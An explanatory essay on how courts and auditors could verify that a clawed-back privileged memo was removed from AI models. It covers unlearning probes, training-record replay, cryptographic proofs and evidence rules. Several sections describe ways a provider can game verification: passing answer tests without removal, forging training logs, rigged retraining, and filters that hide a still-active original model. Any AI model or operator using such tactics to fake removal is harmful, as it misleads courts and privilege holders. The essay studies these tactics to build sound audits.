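Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for such information in January. They used the TOFU benchmark of invented authors and three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the set that the model was supposed to forget. They then split the information in the original model into two parts:

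information in the original = information lost in unlearning + information still shared with the unlearned model

The last term is what remains. They measured it in bits, where one bit is enough to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question with certainty. These are the results for the Llama model, next to a standard score based on its answers:

| Method | Score from answers (higher is better) | Bits remaining (lower is better) |
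|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The near-zero figure for retraining indicates that the probes were not merely picking up a difference in subject matter between the two sets of texts, because they would have found that in the retrained model too. The two measures can also rank methods differently. On the Gemma model, NPO scored 0.73 on its answers against 0.56 for RMU, but it left 0.23 bits against RMU's 0.07. RMU's lower figure may be partly due to its method, which scrambles the activations that the probes read.

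Models with more remaining information were easier to attack with techniques that bring removed knowledge back, and the amount remaining predicted the success of those attacks better than a membership test did. But the method measures only what its probes can find, which is a minimum. A high figure shows that removal failed, but a better probe might still find more when the figure is low. Goel and colleagues say they can't offer a certified guarantee. A probe also needs many examples to learn from, and a two-page memo provides few.

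*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed in November that a provider can make a model pass several tests of its answers without removing anything from its internal representation of the data. These tests are unreliable because all their evidence passes through an interface the provider controls. Inspecting the model's internals can therefore be necessary.

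Their alternative compares activations in the original and unlearned models. It checks which units respond to an item, how far the item's representation has moved, and whether that representation still has the same neighbors and fits among similar items. To pass, a model must show more change on at least two of these signs for the removed items than for matched items that the provider kept. The check was right 98.9 percent of the time for requests to remove a whole category of images and 94.9 percent for requests to remove individual images. It also rejected more than 99 percent of the models that only appeared to have unlearned the items.

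Partial removal was harder to catch. When the researchers removed only three-quarters of the individual images in a request, the result still passed the check 65 percent of the time. They tested only image classifiers, and their check requires the original model and a trustworthy system for reading the activations. A provider that deleted the original weights to comply with a court order can't supply the original model, which is a reason to sequester the old checkpoint.

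### A signal that the provider builds in

A provider could also design its removal to leave evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, another November paper, measure how much less likely each token of a text has become:

gap = average of (log of the original model's probability − log of the unlearned model's probability)

If the probability of the settlement figure falls from 0.6 to 0.05, its gap is about 2.5. They call a removal auditable if the gap is clearly larger for the texts requested for removal than for the others. They tested whether eleven methods made removals auditable, made the model forget the requested texts, preserved its other knowledge, and hid from outsiders which texts the provider had removed. No method met all four criteria.

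Their solution adds further training that pushes the average gap for the requested texts to at least 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. On one TOFU test with an 8-billion-weight model, this raised gradient ascent's AUC from 0.623 to 1.000 in separating the requested texts from the rest. This is clear evidence that the provider acted on those texts, but it doesn't show that the model now resembles one that never saw them. A gap that large could also cause the Streisand effect described earlier. The researchers acknowledge that an outsider who obtained the weights might use the gap to extract the removed data.

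The way they hide the gap is a bigger problem for a clawback, because the original model still writes the answers and still has the requested texts in its weights. The unlearned model only detects answers that should not go out, and the system then tries again, so the system is an elaborate output filter. A court that saw only the audit score might believe that the provider had withdrawn the old model when it was still in daily use.

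### What a result means

| Test | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model learned the passage, unless the wording is common or easy to guess | Little, unless the same prompts worked on the old model |
| Membership inference without matched comparison models | A reason to ask for training records, but no proof | Almost nothing about one document in a large model |
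| Membership inference with matched comparison models | Evidence with a measurable false-positive rate | Useful only if the test usually catches models that did learn the document |
| Random marker | The model trained on the marked page, with a known limit on the chance of error | The marker is gone or the model never learned it, and the memo's advice may remain |
| Comparison with a retrained model | The removal fell short or damaged the model, if retraining itself passes the test | This test can't tell the two models apart, though another might |
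| Repeated audit of the method | The method breaks any guarantee below the measured ε | The auditor didn't disprove the guarantee |
| Internal activations | Information about the document remains, even if the answers look clean | These probes found none |
| Built-in signal | The provider changed how the model handles the document | The provider did nothing, or used a method that leaves no signal |

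## Proving removal from training records

Besides testing the finished model, a provider can offer records of how it trained the current weights. If the records show that it retrained from a checkpoint that was never trained on the memo, using data that excludes it, nobody has to infer the removal from the model's answers. However, this evidence depends on trusting the provider, because the provider writes the records.

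### One set of weights, two histories

No inspection of the weights can prove removal, according to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, because the same weights can result from training with a document or without it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training changes the weights in small steps, and each step uses only the average slope over a batch of texts.
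2. Different batches can have almost the same average.
3. Anyone who repeats a step on other equipment may get a slightly different result, so a checker has to tolerate a small error.
4. The provider holds the full record of the original training, with every checkpoint and batch.

For example, a model with one weight might train on a batch of four texts with slopes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and, for the memo, 0.5, which average 0.3. If a shipping letter also has a slope of 0.5, the provider can write it into the record in place of the memo. The average stays the same, so a checker who repeats the step finds nothing wrong. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A provider that did it wherever the memo appeared would have a training record that omits the memo but still produces the weights the model already had. It could then claim to have removed the memo, or deny ever having used it.

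"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning can be defined and audited only as a procedure. The provider has to show, in a way outsiders can check, that it ran a method designed to remove the document. Certified removal needs this evidence too, because its mathematical guarantee doesn't apply if the provider ran a different method.

Part of Thudi and colleagues' argument matters less in court, because a judge wants to know what happened, and showing that a model could have been produced without the memo doesn't show that it was. They also compare training to building a Lego castle from friends' bricks, and ask whether the builder has to change anything if one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical one. The question is easier for a clawback because all 60 copies of the memo's text in the e-mail thread contain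 the same client's privileged advice, so one copy can't replace another. But their warning that a training record can replay correctly and still be false applies in full.

### How hard it is to forge a record

Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They sampled substitute batches at random and kept the one that led closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about one millionth. Large batches make forging easier because replacing one text changes the average less. If the replacement's slope differs by 0.2, the average slope moves by 0.05 in a batch of four texts, but by only 0.0002 in a batch of 1,000.

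Whether one millionth is small enough depends on how much honest reruns differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors often add in whichever order is fastest at the time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found no error when the digit network was rerun on the same hardware and software with the order fixed, and an error of about one millionth between two different processor models.

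Suliman and colleagues then forged records. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, so a checker who knew the normal range would notice. But a clawback usually concerns one document, and replacing a single example was harder to detect. The error then ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest level. In bfloat16, the low-precision number format that X's language models used, it was sometimes no larger than honest error. The largest network they tested had 5.7 million weights, so these margins may not hold for a commercial model.

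*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives a theoretical result that helps the checker. It identifies conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given step, and every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met them. Teodora Baluta, who presented the work, proposes it as a way for parties and a court to settle disputes over training data "beyond reasonable doubt". Suliman and colleagues object that her approach allows no error, which they consider unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable.

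Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare a usable substitute is. If ε is the error the checker allows, the share of possible data points that could stand in for the original shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

In this expression, d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is roughly the number of ways to change the point without much effect on the slope. If d − r is 10 and ε is one millionth, the expression equals 10⁻³⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests might expose. But the result assumes that the data are well spread out. In a production with 60 copies of one memo, a forger could substitute one copy for another without inventing any data.

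### What the record should contain

A useful record lets an outsider repeat the training and shows that nobody has edited it since.

| Part of the record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of every training document | Check whether an exact copy of the memo was in the data |
| Order of documents in each batch | Repeat the steps in the same sequence |
| Random seeds and step sizes | Reproduce the settings that varied during training |
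| Checkpoints, including the training program's internal state | Start from any saved point |
| Software versions and processor model | Tell honest error from forgery |
| Signed, dated log | Detect later changes |

Apart from the checkpoints, the records take little space. X used 32 bytes per batch for the seed, step size and similar details, plus a list of document identifiers. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the log and list took about 4 megabytes, 0.04 percent of the size of one checkpoint. The provider should use random numbers as identifiers, because a file name such as "Settlement ceiling $3m" would disclose the advice.

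Hashes alone don't stop a dishonest provider, as X acknowledges, because whoever controls both a file and its recorded hash can change both. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

If each log entry's hash is computed partly from the previous entry's hash, changing an old entry changes every later hash. A provider that deposits the latest hash with an outsider each day can't secretly alter last month's training records after a clawback notice arrives. The timing matters because the provider made those deposits before it knew which document it might later want to hide.

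### Replaying one segment

Suppose the provider in version C says it has retrained the shared model without the memo. An auditor could check one segment of that training, from one checkpoint to the next, like this:

1. Choose the segment without warning the provider.
2. Hash the starting checkpoint, the data and the log, and compare the results with the deposited hashes.
3. Confirm that the memo's hash is missing from the segment's data list, and search the texts themselves for near copies.
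4. Load the checkpoint, set the recorded seeds and run the batches in the recorded order.
5. Measure the distance between the replayed weights and those in the next checkpoint:

error = √(sum of (replayed weight − recorded weight)² over all weights)

6. Compare the error with a limit set beforehand from honest reruns on the same two kinds of equipment.

The last step can reject an honest record or accept a forged one. Suliman and colleagues describe a checker who allows an error of only 10⁻⁸, which is normal on her own processor. She would reject an honest record from a different processor, where the error can reach 10⁻⁶. If she raises the limit to 10⁻⁶, she leaves more room for forgery. In version B, the opponent can avoid this problem by training the adapter on a single processor and keeping that processor, so that the auditor can demand an exact match.

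Random spot checks are weak when the audit concerns only one document. If the provider has forged one of 1,000 segments, an auditor who replays 50 at random has a 5 percent chance of including the forged one. She should instead use the original training record to find the batches that contained the memo, then check the same points in the new run. With X's method, she only has to confirm that blanks replaced the deleted text and nothing else changed.

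### Cryptographic proof

Replay requires the auditor to see the data and repeat the computation. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that works in rounds and replaces replay with a cryptographic proof, a string of data that someone can check without access to the training data or weights. Producing a valid proof of a false statement is computationally infeasible.

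After each round of training or removal, the provider publishes separate hashes of the model, the training program's state, the list of training documents and the list of removed documents. It can't later substitute a different model or list without changing the corresponding hash.

The proof shows that the new model came from the old one by the agreed procedure, that the lists of training documents and removed documents have no document in common, and that nobody has taken anything off the removed list. This last condition prevents the provider from deleting a document and restoring it later.

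Every user checks each round's proof against the old and new hashes, or trusts an auditor to do so. A user who asked for a removal also gets a proof that the document is on the removed list, which implies that it isn't in the training data.

The proof shows only that the agreed procedure ran. Eisenhofer and colleagues also applied their system to approximate methods, including one that works like gradient ascent. A valid proof that a provider ran gradient ascent does not show how much of the memo remains in the model, so a court would need to know which procedure the proof covers.

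The cost is very high for such small models. These are the times for training on 100 examples, each described by ten numbers, in three passes:

| Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

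The largest of these networks has about 50 weights. A language model with 7 billion weights has about 140 million times as many, and it trains on far more than 100 examples.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the proofs more flexible by giving each piece of data a switch. Turning the switch off removes that piece from every later calculation without requiring a new set of equations. Outsiders can't see which pieces the provider switched off, or how many. The design could in principle cover any model trained by gradient descent, but it starts with retraining from scratch, so a provider would pay for the whole training run again as well as for the proof.

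### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program and uses a manufacturer-installed key to sign a statement that this program produced this result. For a clawback, the chip could sign a statement that a particular training program started from a particular checkpoint, read a data list without the memo and produced the weights now in use.

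*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier scheme by Weng and colleagues that produces signed evidence of unlearning using SGX, Intel's technology for running code in a sealed area of a chip. As with a cryptographic proof, the permitted error can be zero, because the checker relies on the signature instead of repeating the calculation on other equipment. But the checker has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the sealed area. The signature also covers only the data that entered that area, so a provider could supply a data list in which the privileged memo appears under another name.

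### A true record of a rigged retraining

Even zero replay error doesn't prove that the removed data no longer influence the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a provider can pass both replay checks and tests based on planted marks, such as Athena's, while keeping much of what the model learned from those data. The provider retrains without them but chooses batches of the remaining data that push the weights in a similar direction to the removed data. Looking for forged entries won't reveal this, because the record is accurate and every step replays.

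This depends on the provider's freedom to choose the batches. Wang and colleagues propose removing that freedom by selecting batches at random, in a way the provider can't steer and anyone can verify. Reusing the original batches with a blank, as X does, should have a similar effect if the provider deposited the plan's hash before the dispute.

Neither measure deals with near-duplicates, which have almost the same effect as the removed text whichever batch they fall into. Wang and colleagues therefore also require the provider to prove how similar each text's effect on the weights is to the removed text's, and they flag the closest matches. A flag doesn't prove cheating, because two customers can innocently submit similar letters, but in the memo's case it could lead the auditor to the other 59 copies.

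The danger is probably smaller for a distinctive memo than for the data in these experiments. A shipping letter may push many weights in the same direction as the memo, but it is unlikely to teach a model to settle below $3 million. In version B, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) also forbids the opponent from picking training texts for their resemblance to the memo, because that would be using the memo.

### What a complete record leaves out

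A perfect record of the retraining can show that the memo's file was absent, but not that its content was. If a director had summarized the advice in an e-mail ("they think we should take anything under three"), that e-mail would have its own hash and would legitimately appear on the data list. Eisenhofer and colleagues' guarantee likewise doesn't cover a provider that adds the same text again under a new identifier. They note that a public log of additions could reveal the match, but that it would be hard to tell whether the provider had added the text back or an honest user had the same text.

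The record also covers only the systems that write to it. X's replay removes the deleted text from the store used for retraining, but not from backups, caches or older checkpoints. The record would also miss any experiment an engineer ran without logging it. Proof that a clean model exists does not show that customers are using it, which Eisenhofer and colleagues treat as a separate problem. To check this, an auditor can hash the weights on the live server and compare the result with the record. If the provider has compressed the model, the hashes will differ, so the provider has to log the compression as well.

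Finally, the old model's answers may have spread privileged material before the provider withdrew the model. *Forget Unlearning* shows that when people choose what to delete after seeing a published model, the records in a database can come to depend on one another, and retraining without a deleted record may not protect it. The memo's advice could likewise survive in the old model's answers. If a user posted such an answer online and the provider collected the post, the new training record would list it as ordinary web text. The auditor therefore needs to know how long the old model was in service and whether later training data include its answers or text that people wrote with its help.

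## Presenting proof of removal to a court

A party can present training records and test results to a judge through a certificate, a sworn statement or an expert's testimony. Courts already use all three to decide whether a party has deleted ordinary files.

### Proving that ordinary files are gone

The simplest proof is a certificate, a signed statement that a party has returned or destroyed the documents. In *RIPL v. Google*, the judge upheld a clawback and gave the plaintiff ten days to certify that it had deleted or destroyed every unredacted copy, as the e-discovery company CloudNine reports. An order can also cover material derived from the documents. In 2014 an Illinois federal court hearing lawsuits over the contraceptives Yasmin and Yaz told the plaintiffs to return privileged slide presentations and destroy all work product reflecting their content, according to the case digest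 eDiscovery Law. That wording would cover an AI-generated summary of the slides.

A certificate of removal without supporting evidence gives the other side nothing to check. eDiscovery Today's *Defendant Must Return Documents* (2023) describes a protective order that required each recipient to certify return or destruction in writing. The parties still went back to court over the use of protected documents in an Austrian lawsuit, and the judge ordered the documents returned.

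A detailed sworn declaration is better proof. In *PlayUp v. Mintas*, a Nevada case about finding documents rather than deleting them, a man named Simic had to describe his search under penalty of perjury. When doubts remained, the judge gave him a "final opportunity" to list each item and account he had searched and explain how, according to the ruling on FindLaw. The other side could still renew its request for a forensic examination, in which a specialist inspects the device itself. The US District Court for the District of Nevada found that such examinations are authorized by Civil Rule 34(a)(1), which lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information.

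Judges don't routinely order forensic examinations. In a case described in eDiscovery Law's *Court Denies Request for Forensic Examination of Opposing Party's Hard Drives*, the court let a party's own lawyers search that party's computers first.

*CEATS, Inc. v. TicketNetwork, Inc.*, a 2021 federal district court decision from eastern Texas, shows what an examination can add. TicketNetwork had produced a list of affiliated websites that only outside lawyers and certain others could see. In January 2019, CEATS's chief executive, Milford Skane, emailed the list to TicketNetwork's chief executive with a settlement demand. Skane swore that he had never read the list or saved it to any device.

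The court appointed two neutral examiners at CEATS's expense. One found a shortcut file on Skane's computer showing that the list had been on his desktop. Windows creates such a file when someone clicks on a document. The examiner also found two temporary copies, created when someone opened the list from an e-mail. Their hashes differed from the original's, so a search for the original's hash would have missed both. Skane's account held only seven e-mails from a period of more than five weeks, compared with 200 to 400 in other months. He admitted deleting about a month of e-mails and called it "overkill". The court found that he had opened, downloaded or saved the list twice.

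That answer took a long time. The Fifth Circuit (2023), the appeals court for Texas, noted that the further hearings came nearly two years after the first one. An AI provider might replace its model several times in that period. The court largely vacated the sanctions. IP Update's *CEO Punches Ticket and Avoids Sanctions Based on Receiving Confidential Documents* (2023) summarizes the reasons as due process, the severity of the penalty and the need for specific findings on the money owed.

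### What changes for a model

Skane's computer held evidence against him because ordinary software leaves traces of particular files. A model's weights contain no shortcut or temporary copy of the memo, so an examiner can find such traces only in the model's data lists, training logs and saved checkpoints.

A lawyer can swear that he emptied a folder, but he has no first-hand knowledge of what data a provider used for training, so that testimony should come from the engineer who ran it. Her declaration should identify the model by version and hash, because a statement that "the model" no longer contains a privileged memo may be true of one release and false of the next.

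A party presenting proof of removal should state exactly what the provider did. "We never trained on the memo", "we retrained without it", "we altered the weights to suppress it" and "we block it from appearing in answers" are four different claims, and each needs different evidence. If the provider calls all of them "deletion", the judge cannot tell what it has proved.

Finally, a test of a model must itself be shown to work. Xue and colleagues define verification as a yes-or-no verdict on the model after unlearning. *SMS* (2025) sets a stricter condition that suits a court better. The method must detect the data in the original model and no longer detect them in the new one.

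Zhou and colleagues point out that running more tests doesn't remove the provider's control over the evidence. A court therefore needs someone independent to obtain the model and the records, and someone to interpret them.

### Who should have to prove removal

Rule 26(b)(5)(B) specifies what the recipient must do with a privileged document, but not who must prove that the recipient has done it. Any of the three organizations involved could reasonably bear that burden.

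The receiving party chose the AI system, knows which account it used, and has the duty to return or destroy copies. *Celanese* put the burden on the side that had read the documents for much the same reason. But the opponent in version C, the consumer service, can't see the provider's training data. Tillman, the litigant who gave an AI agent access to his case folder, also couldn't certify what happened inside his provider's systems.

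The provider has the logs and checkpoints, so it can prove removal more cheaply than anyone else. But it usually isn't a party to the lawsuit and never asked for the memo. A party can subpoena the provider under Civil Rule 45, which covers copying, testing and sampling electronic information, but the rule also protects non-parties from undue burden and significant expense. Proving that a shared model no longer contains the memo could cost more than the lawsuit is worth.

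The producing party made the original mistake and wants a court order, so it would normally have to prove the facts behind that order. It already has to prove that it kept the privilege. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* describes a New York ruling that Rule 502(b) is "an elements test, not a balancing test". Arena, the company in that case, failed on one element, reasonable precautions. Its vendor had followed instructions to mark documents as non-privileged if they mentioned certain names linked to the other side, and one of those names belonged to an Arena lawyer. Even perfect proof of removal would not have saved Arena's privilege. The producing party knows less than anyone, though, about what a model has learned.

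The most workable answer is to divide the burden of proof, as a draft federal rule on deepfakes would do. Under the proposal from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a party alleging that evidence is an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. Only then would the other side have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic.

To claw back the memo, the company would first have to produce some evidence that it reached an AI system, such as a prompt log or a witness's admission. The opponent would then have to prove what happened to everything it controls and show that it had pressed the provider to account for the rest. The provider would have to supply records and a witness, but it would carry the burden of proof only if it relied on the removal for its own purposes, such as getting a restriction on its model lifted.

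The ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", is high enough for these findings. A privilege holder might prefer the "clear and convincing" evidence that *MacDonald Estate* required from firms that screened their lawyers, but many honest recipients who depend on a provider's records couldn't meet that standard. A better safeguard is to require the best available evidence, as *Celanese* did, so that a party with access to a training record can't offer a few chatbot prompts instead.

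### An unlearning audit under Rule 702

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, her testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added that standard to the rule's text because, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh.

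A judge deciding whether a document is privileged is not bound by most evidence rules, and judges often apply Rule 702 less strictly when no jury is present. But before relying on an audit, a judge still has to know whether it works. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several factors for deciding that, and an unlearning audit satisfies some better than others.

On **testing**, the expert should have tried her method on models whose history she knows. Here, those would be a checkpoint from before the training, the model that learned from the memo, and the new model. Success on a public benchmark is weaker support for the method. Under the committee's draft note on AI evidence, judges should consider whether anyone has validated a process in circumstances similar to the case, and a benchmark that tests the removal of 400 questions about invented authors is not very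 similar to removing one legal memo.

The **error rate** has to include both false alarms and missed traces, measured on letters similar to the memo. An audit of a large shared model will often fail this requirement because it lacks comparison models.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold at which a document counts as removed. An expert who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any method pass. The parties can set their own standard by agreeing on the prompts, the number of attempts and the threshold before testing.

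**Acceptance**, which *Daubert* considered together with peer review and publication, varies with the claim. Researchers widely accept a model retrained without the data as the right point of comparison. They disagree sharply about whether membership inference can prove anything about one document in a commercial model. *SMS* calls existing verification methods infeasible for approximate unlearning and for genuine samples, meaning data nobody marked in advance. The memo is unmarked, and a provider may well use an approximate method on it. *SMS* proposes a rival method, which creates an incentive to stress these failures, but the tests described earlier support much of the criticism.

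A judge could admit an expert's account of her tests and their results but exclude her conclusion that "the memo has been removed". A replayed training record supports a stronger opinion, because the expert can say which texts were used in training and how closely the replay matched the original.

### Proposed Rule 707

A provider may prefer to offer a printout from its own software that reads "removal verified" instead of calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would address this kind of evidence by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

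The proposal is not in force. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, and the public could comment from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move forward for now. It had a narrower version, limited to artificial intelligence, that would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert. That version would need a new round of public comment.

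Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the proposed rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee met again in Boston on October 15, and Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules altogether.

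Even if the revised rule took effect, its title limits it to evidence "presented at trial", and judges decide most clawback disputes before trial. The current rules already cover an expert who relies on an AI tool. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the gap concerns witnesses who are not experts, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Such witnesses would include a provider's support agent who reads "removal verified" from a screen.

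Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic process without coming to court. This is convenient for training logs, but the committee stresses that certification establishes authenticity, not reliability. A judge can still borrow questions from the committee's draft note, including what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

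### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a test detects the memo in 40 percent of models trained on it and wrongly reports it in 1 percent of models that were not. A real test for one document in a large model may do worse. Suppose also that, before the test, the judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that traces of the memo remain.

Out of 1,000 such cases, 500 models would have traces and 500 would not. The test would miss 300 of the models with traces and correctly clear 495 of the others. It would therefore clear 795 models, and 300 of them, or 38 percent, would still have traces:

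chance that traces remain = (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.38

A positive result would be much more informative. The test would flag 200 models with traces and only 5 without, so a positive result would raise the chance that a model has traces to about 98 percent.

After the clean result, there is a 62 percent chance that the memo is gone, which satisfies the "more likely than not" standard. Most of that 62 percent comes from the judge's starting estimate, and very little comes from the test. The expert should therefore report the test's two error rates and leave the starting estimate to the judge. Repeating the test adds little, because the same test on the same model will usually miss the same thing each time. Six clean results would lower the chance of traces to about 5 percent if their errors were unrelated.

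Now suppose the provider says it retrained the model, and an auditor replays every part of the new run where the memo would have appeared. Assume she accepts 98 percent of honest records and 5 percent of false ones, including records that overlook a near copy. Of the models that passed the first test, 15 of the 300 with traces and 485 of the 495 clean ones would also pass the replay. The chance that traces remain in a model that passes both would drop to 15 in 500, or 3 percent.

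| Judge's starting estimate that traces remain | After a clean test | After a clean test and a successful replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 38% | 3% |
| 90% | 85% | 22% |

The improvement depends on the auditor choosing what to replay. With the random spot checks described earlier, which miss a single forged segment 95 percent of the time, the 38 percent would fall only to 37 percent. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. A dishonest provider that controlled both the model under test and the records could defeat both, and the 3 percent would then be too low.

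The last column doesn't apply after approximate unlearning, because a replay of that procedure doesn't show how much of the memo is left.

### Testing for the memo without spreading it

These tests require the memo's exact text, and typing it into the live consumer service would submit it to the provider again. Anyone who reads the provider's logs would learn that the company has a settlement ceiling even from the prompt "we recommend settling for any sum below".

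The court can appoint a neutral person to handle the text. Evidence Rule 706 lets it appoint its own expert. She must tell the parties her findings, and any party may question her under oath. Civil Rule 53 lets the court appoint a special master, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer, to manage pretrial matters that the court's judges can't deal with effectively and in time. The appointing order can allow the master to speak to one side alone.

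An expert is probably enough for one adapter. For a shared model, a special master could keep the privileged memo and settle disputes over test prompts while the expert runs the tests. When the opponent questions the expert, the master could also decide in private whether an answer would reveal the memo.

The following protocol is a proposal, not an established court procedure:

1. **Put the protocol in an order.** The order should include a Rule 502(d) clause covering disclosure to the expert, the master and the test system. In eDiscovery Law's *Magistrate Judge Sets Protocol for Plaintiff’s Forensic Examination of Former Employee’s Computer* (2008), the judge issued an order because it could protect privilege in a way that an agreement between lawyers could not.
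2. **Check the expert's independence.** She signs the protective order and discloses her ties to the parties and the provider. eDiscovery Law's *Plaintiff Allowed to Pursue Recovery of Deleted Email at Its Own Expense* describes a similar arrangement, in which the plaintiff's lawyers also had to hand over their communications with the specialist about payment.
3. **Isolate the models.** The provider loads the old and new models, and any checkpoint from before the memo, onto a computer with no network connection. It switches off training, output filters and logging. The expert compares the new model's hash with that of the model customers are using.
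4. **Rehearse on an invented memo.** The opponent and the provider can examine the method and object to it without seeing the real text. The expert then fixes the thresholds and the number of attempts.
5. **Seal the real prompts.** The company gives the memo to the expert or the master only. The expert mixes its passages with decoys that contain other settlement figures, so that an engineer who glimpses the screen can't tell which is genuine. She runs every prompt on every model.
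6. **Remove the test data.** The expert saves all prompts and outputs, including failed attempts, in an encrypted file for the court. She and the provider's engineer then wipe the computer and sign a record of having done so.
7. **Write two reports.** The sealed report contains the prompts and answers. The open one refers to passages by number and gives the results, both error rates and what the tests could not examine. It should not reveal which passage contains a figure or which prompt came closest to producing it.

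The main drawback of this protocol is that it is less fair to the opponent, which has to challenge results without seeing the text behind them. The opponent's expert can check the software, the decoys and the calculations. If that isn't enough, the master can run more prompts the opponent suggests and report only the scores. The order should also set a deadline measured in weeks, given how long the examination in *CEATS* took.

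### A proposed showing for each version

The proof required for each version depends on what the recipient or provider claims to have done. Version C has three rows because the provider may have kept the memo out of training, retrained without it, or altered the existing weights. This table is also a proposal.

| Case | Documents | Witnesses | Tests | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
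| A: retrieval store | Deletion log; list of passages, summaries and notes made from the memo; contract banning training; backup schedule | Opponent's administrator; provider's records manager | Search by document number and by distinctive phrases after the index is rebuilt | The tool no longer holds or retrieves the memo, and its backups expire on a stated date |
| B: adapter, replaced | Training lists for both adapters; hashes; record that the old adapter was sequestered or deleted | Engineer who trained the new adapter | Exact replay on the same processor; sealed prompts on both adapters, if the old one survives | The adapter now in use learned from neither the memo nor its listed copies |
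| C: memo never used | Account settings on the day of submission; dated data lists; record of the exclusion | Provider's data engineer | Hash search and near-copy search of the training data | No training run up to a stated date used the submitted text |
| C: shared model retrained | Old and new training logs; hashes deposited with an outsider; hash of the live model | Provider's training engineer; neutral expert | Replay of every segment where the memo would have appeared; sealed prompts on the old and new models | The live model comes from a run that excluded the memo and the copies found |
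| C: weights altered | Record of the procedure; weights from before and after; list of later updates | Provider's engineer; neutral expert | Sealed tests on both models, repeated after each update | The tests found no trace at the stated detection rate, which falls short of proving removal |

In the retraining case, for example, the engineer could swear that she restarted from a checkpoint saved before the memo entered the data, that the memo and its 59 identified copies were in none of the later batches, and that customers have used only the new weights since a given date. If she did not search for paraphrases, she should say so. The neutral expert can confirm the replay and the hashes, but only the engineer can say whether anyone ran another copy of the old model outside the logged systems.

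## Remedies when removal cannot be shown

A provider may alter the shared model's weights, pass every test and still be unable to prove that the memo is gone. It may also refuse to cooperate. In either case, a judge can limit the damage with orders that don't depend on proof of removal. Most of these orders bind the opponent, because the court has much more power over the opponent than over the provider.

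### Six possible orders

The table runs from the mildest order to the most severe. It leaves out sealing, which a judge can combine with any of them.

| Order | Legal basis | Who bears the cost | Effects of a clawback it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver, and no use of the model's outputs as evidence | Rule 502(b) or a 502(d) order; the ban on use in Rule 26(b)(5)(B) | Opponent, which loses some evidence | No waiver; a small part of the ban on use |
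| Supervised output filter | Rule 26(c) order limiting the opponent to a filtered account, plus the provider's agreement | Company, unless the opponent broke an order | Part of the ban on use |
| Ban on the opponent using the model in the case | Rule 26(c) and the court's power to manage the case | Opponent, which needs another tool | Most of the ban on use, in this case only |
| Costs, damages or contempt | Rule 37(b) and the contempt power; a separate claim for damages | Whoever broke the order or contract | None directly |
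| Replacement of the model by a set date | Provider's agreement, or an order in a case against it | Provider, unless the company agrees to pay | Onward copies retrieved and use ended, from that date |
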